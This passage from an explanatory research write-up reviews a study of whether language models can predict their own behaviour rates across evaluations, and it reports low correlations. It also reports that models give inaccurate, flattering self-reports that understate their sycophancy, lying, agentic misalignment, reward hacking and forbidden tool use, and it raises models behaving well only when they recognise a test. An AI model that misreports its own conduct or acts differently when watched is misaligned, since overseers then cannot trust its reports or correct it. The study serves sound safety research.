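4. They repeat this 300 times and average the correlations. This average is called the reliability.
5. They take its square root.

The square root is needed because both simulated sets contain noise, while a perfect predictor's rates contain none. In the example with 10 samples, two sets of measurements would correlate at about 0.50 with each other, but the true rates would correlate at 0.71 with either set.

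The method somewhat overstates the ceiling. Measured rates vary more than true rates because they include random sampling error, and the simulation treats all of that variation as real. If the simulated sets are as large as the real ones, the method would estimate the ceiling in the example at about 0.83 with 10 samples, when the correct value is 0.71, and at about 0.93 with 50 samples, when the correct value is 0.91.

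Blandfort and Pawar dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of an entry and an evaluation. In nine, the model did not show the behaviour in any test condition, so there was no variation to predict. In the other six, reliability was below 0.5, which put the ceiling below 0.71.

### How well the models predicted their rates

The table gives the average correlation for several prediction methods and the median share of the noise ceiling that each one reached.

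| Source of the prediction | Correlation | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0% |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 16% |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 23% |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 | 27% |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact items | 0.28 | 36% |
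| Other models' average answer about themselves, after seeing the exact items | 0.35 | 47% |
| Other models' average measured behaviour | 0.53 | 69% |

The 0.04 is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems, because a description may not say enough about the situations. Blandfort and Pawar also had another model write new scenarios from the descriptions, ran the tested models on them, and used the resulting rates as predictions. These predictions correlated at only 0.14 with the rates in the original evaluations. So even a model that knew exactly how it would behave in the situations it imagined might not score much higher than 0.14.

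Showing the model the exact items is a fairer test, because the description no longer limits its prediction. The model sees one item at a time, such as a question and the user's objection, and predicts its own outcome. Its predictions are then averaged over up to 20 items per condition. The correlation is still only 0.24.

Noise in the measured rates can't explain most of the shortfall. Dividing a correlation by its ceiling estimates what the correlation would be with unlimited samples, so a model that predicted its rates well would score close to 100% of the ceiling even if the measurements were noisy. A share of 27% means that the predictions account for only about 7% of the variation that isn't noise (0.27 squared is 0.07). In the example, with 20 samples per condition, correcting the overstated ceiling would raise the share only from 27% to 29%.

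Other models' measured behaviour reached 69% of the ceiling on the same noisy rates, so a good predictor could have done well despite the noise. After the noisiest combinations were excluded, each remaining one had an estimated ceiling of at least 0.71, so a perfect predictor should have averaged about 0.71 or more. The models averaged 0.24, which is 0.76 short of a perfect correlation. Roughly 0.47 or more of that shortfall, about three fifths, therefore came from something other than sampling. Unstable predictions don't explain it either, because the models gave similar answers when asked the same questions again.

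### Whose behaviour the answers describe

Asking the model about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well as asking it about itself. With the exact items, the correlation for self-predictions was 0.03 lower than for predictions about agents in general, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher. Any real advantage of asking the model about itself is therefore probably very small.

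A model could answer the general question by working out what it would do itself, since it is also a capable AI agent. If so, equal scores wouldn't show that it lacked self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared each model's answers about itself with every model's behaviour. The answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the models had relied mainly on information specific to themselves, the gap should have been much larger.

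The 0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence than it seems. It comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out some of their individual errors, while the 0.24 comes from one model at a time.

How much these comparisons show depends on how much the models differ. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

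Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average rates, and c is the noise ceiling. The share is about 4% for Capability, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, and about 10% for reward hacking. Even a model that knew itself perfectly could hardly beat a general prediction on those two. The share is about 76% for DiscrimEval, so there was much more for a model to know about itself. Even so, self-predictions scored 0.26 on DiscrimEval, the same as general predictions from the exact items.

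The self-predictions contained a little information that the other models' behaviour lacked. After accounting for that behaviour, the correlation between the self-predictions and the model's own rates was 0.12, and it was positive in 52 of 87 combinations. The extra information could be self-knowledge or could come from features of the items that affect AI agents generally but that the other models' average didn't capture.

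### Does a model know how it differs from others?

These correlations compare conditions within one model. A model that fails to predict where it is most cautious might still correctly rate itself as more cautious than other models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this by comparing models' self-ratings with people's ratings of their behaviour. The average correlation was 0.09. For guardedness (caution), it was −0.14, although human raters and a separate rating model largely agreed about which models were guarded. Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation of 0.40, or 71% of its measurement ceiling, but these self-ratings did not reliably predict how many words the models produced.

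*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that the relationship between self-ratings and behaviour was inconsistent within single models too. For several traits, the higher a model rated itself, the less it generally showed the behaviour in test situations.

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) gives opposing evidence from models that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow task. These models described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions moved back towards normal when further training made them safer. The effect was strong for models fine-tuned on trivia and weaker for those fine-tuned on code. A generic description of AI assistants would not have changed like this. But the training could have changed the models' behaviour and their self-descriptions separately.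 The result also concerns a large overall change, so it doesn't show that a model can predict in which situations it will be harmful.

### Flattering answers

Models also understated their harmful behaviour. The table shows the predicted rate minus the measured rate, in percentage points, for the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. The models made all of these predictions from descriptions.

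| Evaluation | About itself | About AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −8 | +5 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| τ² policy | −12 | −5 |
| MASK | −34 | −19 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 |

On average, models gave rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. But they gave themselves higher rates for Capability, where a high rate is flattering, so they don't always give lower numbers for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings.

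These errors are too one-sided to come from sampling, and the wording of the question seems to matter more. Asking "Would you" invites a model to state a policy, such as "I would not", while asking about AI agents in general invites it to estimate how often something happens. In one comparison, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the question was about the model itself, and 49% when it was about an AI assistant.

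Models may also avoid admissions that sound incriminating. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for reward hacking fell from 75% to 0% when the prompt explicitly described this as picking a wrong answer for points. But attempts to recover hidden self-knowledge by making admissions easier failed. In one attempt, models only had to report how many behaviours on a list they would show, without saying which, and the resulting predictions did not correlate with their behaviour.

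Asking a model about AI agents in general, rather than about itself, removes much of the bias but doesn't make individual predictions more accurate. When models were given descriptions, the average error was 27 points for the general question and 25 for the question about themselves. When they were given the exact items, the errors were 24 and 23 points. The general question is therefore better for estimating an overall level of harmful behaviour than for estimating the rate in a particular condition. For reward hacking, however, the models' answers about themselves were nearly right on average, while their general answers were far too high.

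### Larger models

Larger models did not predict themselves detectably better. Blandfort and Pawar compared model sizes on four evaluations without long interactions. When models predicted themselves from descriptions, the correlation was 0.02 higher for large models than for small ones (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17). When models saw the exact items, the correlation averaged 0.36 for large models and 0.32 for small ones.

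The interval is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to predict themselves better from descriptions, with a correlation of 0.48 between capability and score. With so few entries, a correlation that large could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.12). It almost disappeared when the models saw the exact items.

### Training that changes its own target

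Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on their own measured behaviour. The training used yes-or-no questions about many kinds of behaviour, some worded so that "yes" affirms the behaviour and others so that "no" does. If a model affirms a behaviour 80% of the time when that means saying "yes" and 55% of the time when it means saying "no", its gap is 25 points. These gaps differ a lot between models, so knowing how other models behave doesn't help much in predicting a particular model's gap.

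In training, each prompt contained several example questions and asked the model how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The correct reply was the model's own measured rate. The researchers then tested the models on 40 new categories of behaviour. Because fine-tuning also changed how the models answered the questions, the researchers measured each model's gaps again afterwards. The table gives the correlations between predicted and measured gaps.

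| Model | Before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour | Average change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

All four models became much better at predicting themselves, but training can also change a model's behaviour and leave its predictions out of date. After training, Qwen's predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of training. A second round, on the new behaviour, could change it again, so a researcher would have to repeat the process until the behaviour stopped changing.

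The researchers say that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, also partly describes its old behaviour. The reported figures suggest otherwise, since Llama's predictions fitted its new behaviour much better than its old. The researchers measured the new behaviour on fewer items, but the extra noise should have lowered the correlation between Llama's predictions and its new behaviour.

Gemma and Qwen scored 0.76 before any training, far above the models' results on the nine evaluations. This may be because a general tendency to say "yes" is easier to predict than lying under pressure, and the prompt contains questions that the model can answer internally. Without other models' predictions of the same gaps for comparison, the figure doesn't show privileged access.

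The improvement did not carry over reliably to the original evaluations. Gemma's correlation on DiscrimEval rose by 0.41 after training, but the correlation between its behaviour and the other models' average behaviour also rose, by 0.12, so Gemma had become more typical and easier for anyone to predict. Subtracting that 0.12 leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. The same subtraction leaves smaller gains for the other three models, from 0.07 to 0.14. None of the training produced consistent gains on Capability or sycophancy.

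### Where the test is weak

The exact items contain everything the model needs in the five evaluations without long interactions. In the agent tasks, the model sees only the opening of an exchange that may run for dozens of steps, and it may predict wrongly because it is hard to forecast what a customer or a tool will do next. Leaving the agent tasks out doesn't help self-prediction, though. Over the other five evaluations, the correlations average about 0.31 for questions about the model itself and 0.37 for questions about AI agents in general.

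The two τ² evaluations have only seven test conditions each, so the small number of conditions alone gives a single model's correlation a standard error of about 0.4. Only averages over many models and evaluations are informative.

A correlation also can't measure the accuracy of a model that correctly predicts it would never do something, because the model's behaviour doesn't vary. GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in the PropensityBench test conditions and predicted that it wouldn't, so the researchers had to exclude it there. Including the three excluded entries lowers the average understatement on PropensityBench from 42 points to about 32. But models that did use forbidden tools also predicted that they wouldn't, so a developer can't tell from this prediction whether a model will use them. A model may also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, which the study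 can't detect.

### How this fits with the advantage on short answers

Binder and colleagues' trained models predicted their own short answers better than other models did, and Naphade and colleagues reported an advantage without special training. These results can be consistent with Blandfort and Pawar's, partly because predicting a single answer is different from predicting a rate across many situations. A model might predict one answer by simulating itself, but to use simulation to predict how often it gives in on history questions, it would have to simulate many conversations at once and count the outcomes.

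Blandfort and Pawar tested this difference directly. They trained four models on 30,000 examples about properties of single answers, the kind of training that Binder and colleagues used, and then measured both abilities.

| Model | Accuracy on single answers | Correlation for rates, from descriptions | Correlation for rates, from exact items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
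| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

All four trained models predicted single answers much better than the baseline of always guessing the most common answer, which scored between 38% and 43%. Their predictions of rates barely changed with training. Each model's correlations come from only a few evaluations, so small changes mean little, but the contrast with the gains on single answers is large. No other model tried to predict the single answers, so the experiment doesn't test for privileged access to them.

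The difference between predicting an answer and predicting a rate can't be the whole explanation. When models saw the exact items, they predicted one situation at a time and the researchers did the averaging, but asking about the model itself still brought no benefit. The kind of behaviour probably matters too. When Binder and colleagues asked whether Llama would change its answer after a user questioned it, GPT-4o predicted this as well as Llama did. That test closely resembles the sycophancy evaluation, and the two studies' results agree.

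The resemblance objection suggests another reason. A model given an exact prompt can answer it again, which it can't do with a description of a type of situation. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this effect when they showed models exact questions from the Capability evaluation and asked how another, named model would do. The predictions had a correlation of 0.21 with the named model's results and 0.28 with the predicting model's own results, so the models seem to have relied partly on how they would answer the questions themselves. These figures come from the data used for choosing settings, where models also predicted their own Capability results better than other models' results. That advantage nearly vanished on the test data, so the effect may be weaker than the figures suggest.
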